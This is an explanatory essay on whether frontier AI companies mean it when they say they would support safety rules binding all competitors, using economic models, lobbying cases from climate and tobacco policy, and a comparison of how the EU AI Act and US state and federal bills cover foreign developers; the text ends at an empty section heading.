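# Do Frontier AI Developers Support Rules That Bind Every Provider in a Market?

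## What is the argument that AI rules must bind everyone?

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often say that rules for their work should come from a national government or bind all their competitors, and that a single state or region should not go first. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made this argument to California in August 2025, while the state's legislature was considering SB 53, a bill on the safety of the most capable models. OpenAI (2025) wrote on its website that the United States could "set clear national standards, or risk a patchwork of state rules". It added that Chinese companies "aren't likely to abide by US state laws" and would gain from rules that bogged down their American competitors. In 2024, OpenAI had also asked for federal policy in place of state laws in its letter opposing SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later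 vetoed.

Statements like these rely on the argument that a company is right to oppose a rule that doesn't bind its rivals, but would support the same rule if it bound them all. This can be called the universality argument.

### The premises

The argument is that complying with a rule takes money or time, so competitors in the same market who escape it gain customers or pull ahead in capability. They may escape it because it does not apply to them or because nobody can enforce it against them. On this argument, safety does not improve, since the risky activity has only moved to these competitors. A company under the partial rule therefore opposes it but would support one that binds everyone in the market.

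How much the cost premise matters depends on the rule. OpenAI told Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often cannot. That is a reason to exempt start-ups, but a rather weak reason for OpenAI to object on its own behalf. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 and said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed, such as publishing a safety framework. The cost is arguably small for disclosure of that kind, but larger for a rule that delays a new model by several months.

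The premise about rivals holds only if a rival outside the rule sells something close enough that customers would switch to it, and if customers don't care much about the precautions they would lose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a pressure in the opposite direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When job candidates choose a company because of some responsible practice, he writes, other companies become much more interested in that practice, and customers sometimes have the same effect. He also grants that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. How much business a company loses by following a rule is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one rule to the next.

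Without the premise about safety, the company has only a commercial complaint. Anthropic gives the fullest version of this premise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. It also warned in *When AI Builds Itself* that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. One reader on the forum LessWrong asked which less cautious actors Anthropic meant. The question is fair, because the premise holds only if the rivals outside the rule are less careful than the companies under it, and any developer can believe that of the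 others.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A company could accept them and still back a partial rule as a first step. Anthropic did roughly this with SB 53, because it preferred federal rules but thought AI would advance before Washington agreed on any. The premises give even less support for the promise to back a general rule. Such a rule still costs money, so the company must also believe that it is worth the cost when every competitor pays too, and the premises do not establish that.

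### Why a company might want to be bound

Suppose two companies sell similar models, and a thorough safety test would delay each new release by three months. If both run the test, neither gains an advantage over the other, and the public gets two tested models. If only one runs it, the other has the market to itself for three months, and many customers will have settled on the untested model before the tested one arrives.

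Each company does better by skipping the test, whatever its competitor does. Skipping wins three months of sales if the competitor tests, and avoids losing three months of sales if the competitor skips. Both companies therefore skip, although each would have preferred that both test. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that binds both companies removes the incentive to skip, and each has a selfish reason to welcome it. A law that binds only one puts that company in the worst position and leaves most of the public using an untested model.

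Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 in which more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In the two-company example, stopping alone hurts a company most and protects the public least. Sinofsky's reply is therefore persuasive only to someone who doubts that rivals would fill the gap or who thinks the company should take the loss anyway, though neither view is absurd.

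The example's weak point is its assumption that each company would rather have both test than neither. A company that would rather nobody tested has just as much reason to oppose the one-sided law, and it can safely make the same appeal to a level playing field while no general law is under consideration. Another company might support a general law because it expects to profit when smaller competitors struggle to comply. Critics made this accusation about the July letter, though The Next Web described the motive as alleged, not proven. OpenAI's request that California exempt small developers fits poorly with the accusation.

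The same reasoning can also support a local rule. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models would have growing reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree in large part because they had different competitors in mind. Anthropic was thinking of the other large developers, all of which the California law would cover, while OpenAI was thinking of companies in China.

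### Three meanings of "universal"

The demand that a rule should apply to everyone can mean at least three things, and company statements often slide between them.

A market-wide rule binds every seller in a stated market, which can be a single state, wherever the seller has its headquarters. Anthropic praised SB 53 for creating "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional", and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, also spoke of a level playing field in a California State Senate press release. Neither meant literally every seller, since SB 53 is aimed at large developers and identifies their models by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic approved of its exemptions for start-ups. In this debate, "everyone" seems to mean every company of roughly the speaker's size.

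Complaints about a "patchwork" of state laws are about uniformity, meaning that a rule is the same in every jurisdiction. Fifty different state laws would burden OpenAI, but they would equally burden any competitor that sells across the country, so they would not create an uncovered rival inside the United States. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes a way to get uniformity without Congress. Under what he calls reverse federalism, states pass laws that mirror one another until they form a de facto national standard. Mirrored laws reduce paperwork, but they bring hardly any additional competitors under the rules. Uniformity is even compatible with having no rules. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered and then dropped in 2025 would have treated every state alike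 by stopping all of them from regulating.

A worldwide rule binds developers wherever they work, including those that sell nothing in the United States or Europe. No legislature can enact one, so it would take an agreement between governments. OpenAI asked for something like this in June 2026, calling for an international organization that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes steps that widen in scope. Anthropic would first admit outside evaluators on its own, companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would finally seek terms with authoritarian ones.

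OpenAI's 2025 appeal to California conflated uniformity with coverage. Its complaint about inconsistent standards concerned uniformity, which a federal law could provide. Its remark about Chinese companies concerned coverage, which a federal law would extend only as far as the US government could enforce it against them. The full letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or had a safety agreement with a federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. This would have spared OpenAI some duplicate work, but because both arrangements are voluntary, it would not have placed any new competitor under an obligation.

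Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all also wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, rather than leave this to individual US states or rival national regimes.

### The companies and the laws

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though the exact definition varies by law. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Mistral, in Paris, is the leading European developer, and the main Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Mistral and the Chinese companies publish the trained parameters of many of their models. Others can run and modify these open-weight models without the developer, which makes it harder to say whom a rule binds.

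The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The duties apply to every provider that offers such a model in the EU, whether it is based in San Francisco, Hangzhou or Paris. The Act therefore applies uniformly across the EU market, but not worldwide. Providers can show that they meet the duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any current US state law.

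Both Congress and the states can legislate on AI in the United States, and the states have moved first on frontier models. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. All three laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the Illinois law also requires independent audits. The Trump administration has worked against state regulation. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and another order in June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release.

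Under preemption, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. This makes company statements harder to interpret, because a single bill can create a national duty and abolish state duties, and a company may support it for either reason. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan House draft would have preempted state laws for three years, and that a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

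### Reading the statements as offers

When an AI company says it would accept a rule that also bound its rivals, lawmakers have to judge whether it means it. If it does, it makes sense to widen the rule and expect the company's support. But if the company is politely refusing, a state that shelves its own bill to wait for a national one may end up with neither law.

Developers have become more specific over time about the binding rules they would accept. OpenAI's letter of August 2025 named no federal duty that the company would accept as binding. By July 2026, Lehane was asking for a federal law with independent audits, incident reporting, security standards and whistleblower protections. Amodei had gone further that June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposing mandatory third-party testing of models above a computing threshold and a government power to block their release. These proposals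 are specific enough to compare with the text of a bill.

Anthropic has also made conditional written promises about its own conduct. Its scaling policy once committed it to certain safeguards whatever other developers did. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic had earlier presented some of those recommendations as unilateral commitments. An appendix to the current policy states the conditions. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay development until it does. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will require itself to make a similarly strong argument, but only while it believes the lead is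 significant. No rival or regulator can enforce these promises. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition holds, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know.

In September 2026, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws tried to take the companies at their word. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all frontier laboratories to jointly negotiate and set up a framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. They wrote that the framework was not a substitute for state, federal or international action.

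## How can a company's record test the argument?

The promise that the state legislators relied on in September 2026 also implies a prediction. If a company opposed a partial rule only because the rule left out its rivals, it should support a similar rule that covers them.

Anyone can compare this prediction with what the companies did. The comparison requires care because a company may back a universal rule for reasons unrelated to the argument, or oppose one for honest reasons.

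### A model with two companies

Let *b* be a company's benefit from a rule, *c* its cost of complying, and *s* its loss to rivals the rule doesn't cover. A rule that covers only some providers is worth *b − c − s* to the company, while a universal rule is worth *b − c* because no uncovered rival is left to take its customers.

Suppose that complying costs 10 and that uncovered rivals would take business worth 15. A company with a benefit of 12 loses 13 under the partial rule (12 − 10 − 15) and gains 2 under the universal one (12 − 10). This company is sincere when it says it would support a universal rule. A company with a benefit of only 4 loses 21 under the partial rule and still loses 6 under the universal one. This reluctant company could send a state legislature the same letter as the sincere one, and truthfully say that its rivals would profit from the partial rule, even though it would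 not welcome a universal rule.

The universality argument describes a company correctly only when the company's benefit, *b*, lies between *c* and *c + s*, which here means between 10 and 25. A company with a benefit above 25 would support even the partial rule. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 despite preferring a federal law, which suggests that it either benefits greatly from the rule or expects to lose little to rivals.

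The rule also has to cover the competitors that the company says would take its business. If 5 of the 15 would go to foreign developers outside US law, a federal statute would leave the sincere company 3 worse off, and it could oppose that statute without contradicting itself.

The prisoner's dilemma between rivals is one way *b* can exceed *c*. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes another. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. Both can spend money on safety, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. If the cost and revenue parameters all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, and each company makes a profit of about 0.19. Legal minimums of 0.5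 for the developer's stage and 1 for the finished product double the final safety level and raise each company's profit to 0.25.

The companies could not reach that outcome through a promise alone, because the specialist moves last and does better by cutting back once the developer has paid its share. A law prevents this, so both companies would be willing to pay something to have it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms publicly call for regulation. However, their model describes a supplier and its customer, not two rival developers. It makes sincere support plausible but doesn't show that any AI company's support is sincere.

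A developer might prefer a rule that binds only someone else. If only the specialist has to meet a minimum of 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety and leave the specialist to meet the standard. Safety slips to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to about 0.245, and the specialist's profit falls almost to zero.

### Federal laws that remove state laws

Now suppose state rules already cost each company 8, and Congress proposes a bill that imposes a universal duty and preempts those rules. The reluctant company gains 2 from this package (4 − 10 + 8) and the sincere company gains 10, so both support it. With preemption, a company needs a benefit of only 2, rather than 10, to back the federal duty, so we can no longer tell the two companies apart by their endorsements.

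Industries have asked Congress before to replace state rules with a uniform federal ceiling. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, call this "defensive preemption" and argue that state climate regulation led American industry to seek it. They also cite earlier scholars who traced the first significant federal air pollution laws partly to car makers and soft coal producers, which faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws.

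Two other offers would better distinguish the sincere company from the reluctant one. A federal duty that left state laws in place would still be worth 2 to the sincere company but would leave the reluctant one 6 worse off. The other offer is a choice between the federal package and preemption with no federal duty. The sincere company would take the package, worth 10 against 8, while the reluctant company would choose preemption alone, worth 8 against 2. The moratorium that Congress considered and dropped in 2025 was close to preemption alone. The preemption clauses in the 2026 bills likewise make a plain endorsement of those bills hard to interpret.

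### Rules that cost rivals more

A company can also gain from a universal rule because the rule hurts its competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) points out that a dominant firm can profit from increasing its rivals' costs even if none of them leaves the market. Rivals with higher costs produce less, which allows the dominant firm to raise its price or market share. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. In the simplest case, the strategy is profitable if it raises the price the firm can get for its existing output by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

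A third company might have the same benefit of 4 and the same compliance cost of 10 as the reluctant one. Complying with the universal rule would cost its rivals much more, and it would gain 9 from the business they lost. This advantaged company would therefore gain 3 overall from the universal rule (4 + 9 − 10).

| Value to the company | Sincere | Reluctant | Advantaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Partial rule | −13 | −21 | −21 |
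| Universal rule | +2 | −6 | +3 |
| Universal rule with preemption | +10 | +2 | +11 |
| Preemption alone | +8 | +8 | +8 |

The advantaged company passes the basic test by opposing the partial rule and supporting the universal one, as it said it would. But its appeal to a level playing field is misleading because it expects the universal rule to give it an advantage over competitors.

*The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) models when a firm gains from climate regulation that raises its own costs. In the model, two firms sell the same product but face different costs from the regulation. If the regulation raises a firm's cost per unit by *k* and its rival's by *m*, the firm's profit changes from α²/9 to (α + *m* − 2*k*)²/9, where α is the size of the market. The firm gains only if *m* is more than twice *k*. With α at 100, a rule that adds 1 to the firm's unit cost and 3 to its rival's raises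 the firm's profit from about 1,111 to 1,133. If the rule adds only 1.5 to the rival's cost, the firm's profit falls to about 1,100.

Kennard then tested the idea on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2009. The full sample contained 8,216 publicly traded firms, but missing data cut the two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 observations. A firm counted as a supporter only if it had both disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Kennard's proxy for rivals' costs was the share of a firm's competitors in areas that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves.

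Firms whose competitors faced higher costs were more likely to support the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure of competitors' costs was associated with an increase of around 70 percent in the probability of support, from a base of under 1 percent. A firm's own location in a coal-heavy area was not significantly associated with support. These are correlations, and a firm's location is a rough guide to its costs, but the study is still useful evidence that companies sometimes judge a universal rule by how it affects their competitors.

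The aluminum industry is a harder case for the universality argument. Alcoa supported the bill even though it did not regulate foreign producers and the United States imported around 60 percent of its primary aluminum at the time. Alcoa had secured hydroelectric power for nearly 70 percent of its smelting, while its domestic competitor Noranda depended on a coal-heavy utility and threatened to move to Mexico. Kennard argues that gains against domestic rivals can make up for losses to foreign ones. The bill also contained special provisions for energy-intensive industries exposed to trade, which may explain some of their support.

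Foreign competition still matters in the theory. In Kennard's model, a firm with two similar domestic rivals needs a 1.5-fold cost advantage over them to support regulation. If there are also three foreign sellers outside the rule, it needs a threefold advantage. Genovese (2019), in *Sectors, Pollution, and Trade*, similarly argues that high pollution costs are more likely to turn an industry against a global climate agreement when the industry is heavily exposed to trade. Rivals outside a rule can therefore be a real reason to oppose it, but their existence doesn't determine what a company will do.

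In AI, much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a company needs lawyers and a testing team whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that large developers could use such costs to keep new competitors out, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology companies have strong incentives to favor the rules they are best placed to satisfy. A rule can also favor some developers because of how they release their models. A duty to withdraw a dangerous model after release would be much harder to meet for a developer of open-weight models than for one that keeps its models on its own servers.

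One way to test for this motive is to check whether a company still supports the rule after lawmakers exempt small developers or allow other ways to comply. The sincere company should not much mind changes that leave its serious rivals covered, while the advantaged company would lose part of its reason for supporting the rule.

### A scale of support

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. It can be true, but a listener has little reason to rely on it if a speaker with the opposite intention would say the same.

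ExxonMobil supported a carbon tax, but in a video that Greenpeace secretly recorded in 2021, the company's lobbyist Keith McCoy said that nobody was going to propose one. According to Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism site, McCoy called the company's support an "advocacy tool" and a "great talking point". Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021) reported that Exxon's chief executive apologized and insisted that the remarks did not reflect the company's positions. One lobbyist's remarks don't prove what a whole company intended, but they show how a company can safely ask for a universal rule that it expects never to face.

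Public statements may also differ from what the same organization says elsewhere. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) compared survey answers with written submissions from 348 participants in the European Commission's 2020–2021 consultation on AI regulation, using a language model to score the concern expressed in each text. Business associations expressed more concern about AI risks in their submissions than in their survey answers, a wider gap than in any other group. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat this gap as a direct measure of strategy, because the survey measured how strongly respondents felt, while the model measured how prominent the concern was in the text. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful about inferring a company's preferences from its public letters.

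A statement is more credible when it is costly to make or abandon. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI and distinguishes four kinds of signal: public commitments that are costly to break, costs incurred at the start, costs that fall due later, and initial costs that the speaker can partly recover. Quek tested all four experimentally in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Each could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only partly recoverable costs did so when the costs were low.

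For AI rules, the following scale ranks a company's support roughly by what it commits the company to:

1. **General call.** The company says that governments should regulate AI, but names no duty that it would accept.
2. **Own proposal.** It publishes specific duties. Critics can now quote them back to the company, although it chose them itself and may have left out whatever would hurt.
3. **Endorsement of a named text.** It backs a particular bill or code, including clauses that other people wrote.
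4. **Acceptance of a binding duty.** It agrees that an enforceable obligation should apply to its own models, and does not seek an exemption or try to weaken the penalties.
5. **Spending to pass it.** It puts money or lobbyists behind the text with the duty still in it.

OpenAI's July 2026 request for a federal law with independent audits and Amodei's June proposal to let the government block releases both belong at step two. They are much more informative than a general call for regulation, but they don't show how the company would treat a bill drafted by someone else.

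The steps don't always come in order. A company can spend heavily on a bill while its lobbyists try to remove the main obligation, so its spending counts at step five only if it went toward passing the duty. Kennard's strict definition of support required both lobbying and a public position for the same reason. Evidence from climate policy also suggests that firms can make easy commitments without making demanding ones. *U.S. corporations' climate change strategies in response to foreign and domestic regulation* reports that firms with experience of both foreign and domestic regulation were less likely to adopt emission reduction plans than firms with experience of only one. The proposed explanation is that attention and uncertainty lead firms to favor gestures that signal involvement over plans that outsiders could hold them to.

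### What has to be held equal

A fair comparison needs a partial rule and a universal rule that are nearly the same except in whom they cover. The most obvious difference to avoid is in stringency. If the universal rule is stricter and costs 14 instead of 10, the sincere company loses 2 and opposes it. If the universal rule is weak and costs only 3, the reluctant company gains 1 and supports it. Neither reaction is much evidence of whether the company meant its promise, which concerned the original rule. So a company that opposed a state licensing scheme and later endorsed a federal disclosure law has not passed the test.

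A company may care more about how a federal standard affects its liability than about the duty the standard imposes, because it expects to use compliance as a defense in court. The tobacco company Philip Morris had several motives for supporting US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco, which Congress granted in 2009. In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), McDaniel and Malone searched the company's internal documents and found that it wanted regulation to improve its public image and legitimacy, and to change the litigation it faced. The company's own market research indicated that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF (2005), the university that publicized the study.

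The 2009 law had other attractions for the company. In *Compromise or Capitulation*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) note that the law preempted state product standards and exempted cigarettes already on the market by February 2007 from the approval that new products would need. They argue that even a perfect law would have favored Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and the company was the market leader. The three criticized the compromise, but the provisions they list are in the statute. Philip Morris would score highly on the scale above, and its support was real, but that support was no assurance that the company shared the health advocates' aims.

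Timing also complicates the test, because the cost of complying with a rule can change. Colorado's largest electricity provider, Xcel Energy, opposed a renewable energy standard in 2004. Kennard recounts that Xcel then found the standard burdened its competitors' older gas plants far more than its own, and by 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter one. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) presents a theory of how businesses move from opposition to support over several rounds of policymaking. An AI developer that has already built a testing team to satisfy one law will spend less to comply with the next. If its cost falls from 10 to 3, a reluctant company becomes a supporter even if it was insincere at the start. Positions taken within a few months of each other are therefore the best ones to compare.

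A company's support for a bill is much stronger evidence of sincerity when the bill might pass and that support could make the difference than when the bill is hopeless. Suppose a reluctant company would gain goodwill worth 1 by endorsing a universal rule that would cost it 6 if passed. If its endorsement raises the chance of passage by 5 percentage points, the expected cost is 0.3 and the company gains by endorsing. If its endorsement raises the chance by 50 points, the expected cost is 3 and the company does better to stay quiet. Silence on a hopeless bill is also weak evidence of opposition, since a sincere company may see little point in spending money on it.

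Silence is neither support nor opposition, so the fair entry for a company that has said nothing is "no known position". Sometimes a company stays quiet while others speak for it. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how Philip Morris worked through trade associations and other businesses to oppose ingredient disclosure rules in Massachusetts, which made local opposition look broad. A trade association's position belongs in the record under the association's name, with a note of which developers are members and whether any of them publicly disagreed. Attributing the position to every member would be unfair, because members are often divided.

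A company's silence is some evidence against the argument if the company had earlier promised support. If it asked for a universal rule and then said nothing when one was introduced on similar terms, the prediction failed in that case, though less severely than if the company had opposed the rule. The silence is stronger evidence if the company was commenting on other AI bills at the time.

### Can a company be inconsistent and right?

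A defender of the companies could object that a company's hypocrisy doesn't make its argument false. If a state rule would move dangerous work to less careful developers, it would do so whether or not OpenAI or Meta later kept its word about a federal bill.

A company's record can't show on its own whether the premises about cost, rivals and safety are true. Those premises are claims about the market, so lawmakers need evidence about the market to judge them, such as whether customers switched to uncovered developers after a rule took effect. In the model, the reluctant company's estimate that it would lose 15 to its rivals is as accurate as the sincere company's, and a consistent record wouldn't make either estimate more accurate.

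A company's record helps a legislator judge its promise to support rules that bind every provider, and how far to trust claims that outsiders can't check. Only the company knows its compliance costs in any detail, and usually only it can say which rivals it fears. If it has repeatedly objected that rules left out its rivals, and then opposed similar rules that covered them, a legislator has good reason to ask for the figures behind its claims, and less reason to shelve a state bill in the hope that the company will help pass a national one.

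## Which laws and bills cover every provider in a market?

None of the main rules on frontier AI in the European Union or the United States exempts developers because they are foreign. Coverage depends on how much computing power developers use for training and, in the United States, on their revenue. One federal bill also considers their spending. These tests determine a rule's formal coverage, meaning the companies it applies to on paper. Its effective coverage is usually narrower, because a government may have no practical way to act against a company with no staff, customers or money within its reach.

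### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, and a lab that gives away its weights (the trained parameters) still counts as a provider. The article excludes research and testing before a model's release. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, changed other parts of Article 2 but not the clause quoted above.

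The Act's recitals, which explain its articles and help courts interpret them, are more explicit about fair competition. Recital 21, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for non-discriminatory rules and a level playing field wherever a provider is established. But it refers to "AI systems", the Act's term for working products, which are a separate category from general-purpose models. For models, the binding requirement of equal treatment is in Article 2.

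The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The European Commission's *Recital 106* extends this duty to models trained in other countries, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU from looser copyright rules. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that the policy must respect the opt-outs of copyright holders who refuse to let others mine their works, even if the mining happens outside the EU. However, *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that Article 53, which contains the duty, doesn't mention models trained abroad, and that recitals have less legal force than articles. A foreign provider could therefore dispute whether the duty covers training outside the EU.

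Article 54 of the EU AI Act, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, also requires foreign providers to appoint an authorized representative in the EU before they release a general-purpose model there. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can deal with the representative instead of the provider. Providers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

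A provider's duties depend largely on how much computation was used to train its model. Guidelines from the European Commission treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk class. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest this classification by showing that its model's capabilities do not amount to a systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission, assess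 and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A frontier model is trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A company that trains one is a frontier developer regardless of its revenue, and a large frontier developer if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

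Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Only large developers must produce a risk framework and, in Illinois, undergo an audit. SB 53's $500 million revenue test determines only which developers have the heavier duties, although CSIS treats it as a condition for any coverage under the law.

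In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act. It kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million but, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, would not have counted a developer with revenue of $50 million or less as a frontier developer. On this point, the draft would have covered fewer companies than the state laws it was meant to displace. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that large developers would have had to hire a licensed independent verification organization to audit them every six months.

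Obernolte's next bill dropped the floor. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, has a text dated July 22 and three tiers:

- A frontier developer is any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. It would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
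- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need a published risk framework, a yearly audit and a registration with the Commerce Department.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It alone would have to retain a licensed verification organization, which would report at least every six months.

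The bill measures revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months and includes the company's affiliates. The top tier would probably contain only the biggest American companies and perhaps a Chinese conglomerate such as Alibaba, so most foreign competitors would be too small to face the bill's most demanding routine duty.

The FRONTIER Act has no clause on foreign developers. "Foreign commerce" normally means trade between the United States and other countries, which would fairly clearly include a foreign lab selling access to American customers. A lab that only posts free weights online is a harder case, although the bill's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying. American courts also presume that a statute does not govern conduct abroad unless Congress makes that clear, and the bill does not. It has no equivalent of the EU's authorized representative, and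 no provisions for serving legal papers or collecting fines overseas. A large developer must list any US offices when it registers, but it doesn't need to have one.

| Rule | Basic duties apply to | Heavier duties apply to | Treatment of foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | General-purpose models, from about 10^23 operations | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Covered by name; most need a representative in the EU |
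| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 (signed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Same compute and revenue tests |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $50 million | Those with revenue above $500 million | Same compute and revenue tests |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Those above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, with more duties at $5 billion and $10 billion | Covered if they operate in "interstate or foreign commerce"; no US agent required |

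### A foreign lab that publishes its weights

Suppose a lab in Asia trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and lets anyone download the weights. Over the past three years, the lab has earned $300 million, most of it in the last year, and spent $600 million on AI development. It has no office in the United States or the EU.

| Rule | The lab's duties | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All the duties for general-purpose models and for systemic risk, plus a representative in the EU | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
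| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Transparency report and incident reports | The states' attorneys general |
| Great American AI Act | Transparency report, and incident reports to CAISI | The US attorney general and, in some cases, state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency report, incident reports and obedience to any emergency order | The US attorney general and, for the reports, state attorneys general who opt in |

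The lab used 20 times as much computing power as the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so it can't use the open-source exemption from appointing a representative. In the United States it stays in the lowest tier throughout, because it earns or spends too little for the heavier duties. An American lab with the same figures would too, so the lighter treatment comes from the lab's size. OpenAI had asked California to spare small developers.

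The FRONTIER Act requires rather little of developers in its lowest tier. A transparency report must describe the risk assessments a developer carried out under its risk framework, but developers in this tier don't have to write a framework. They could meet much of the reporting requirement by publishing the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, along with a way to contact them.

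The result changes if the lab earns $300 million and spends $600 million every year. It would then spend $1.8 billion over 36 months, so the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer and require it to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. Under the state laws, it would still be in the lowest tier because its annual revenue is below $500 million. The federal bill is therefore better at covering a lab that spends heavily before it has many customers.

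### From formal to effective coverage

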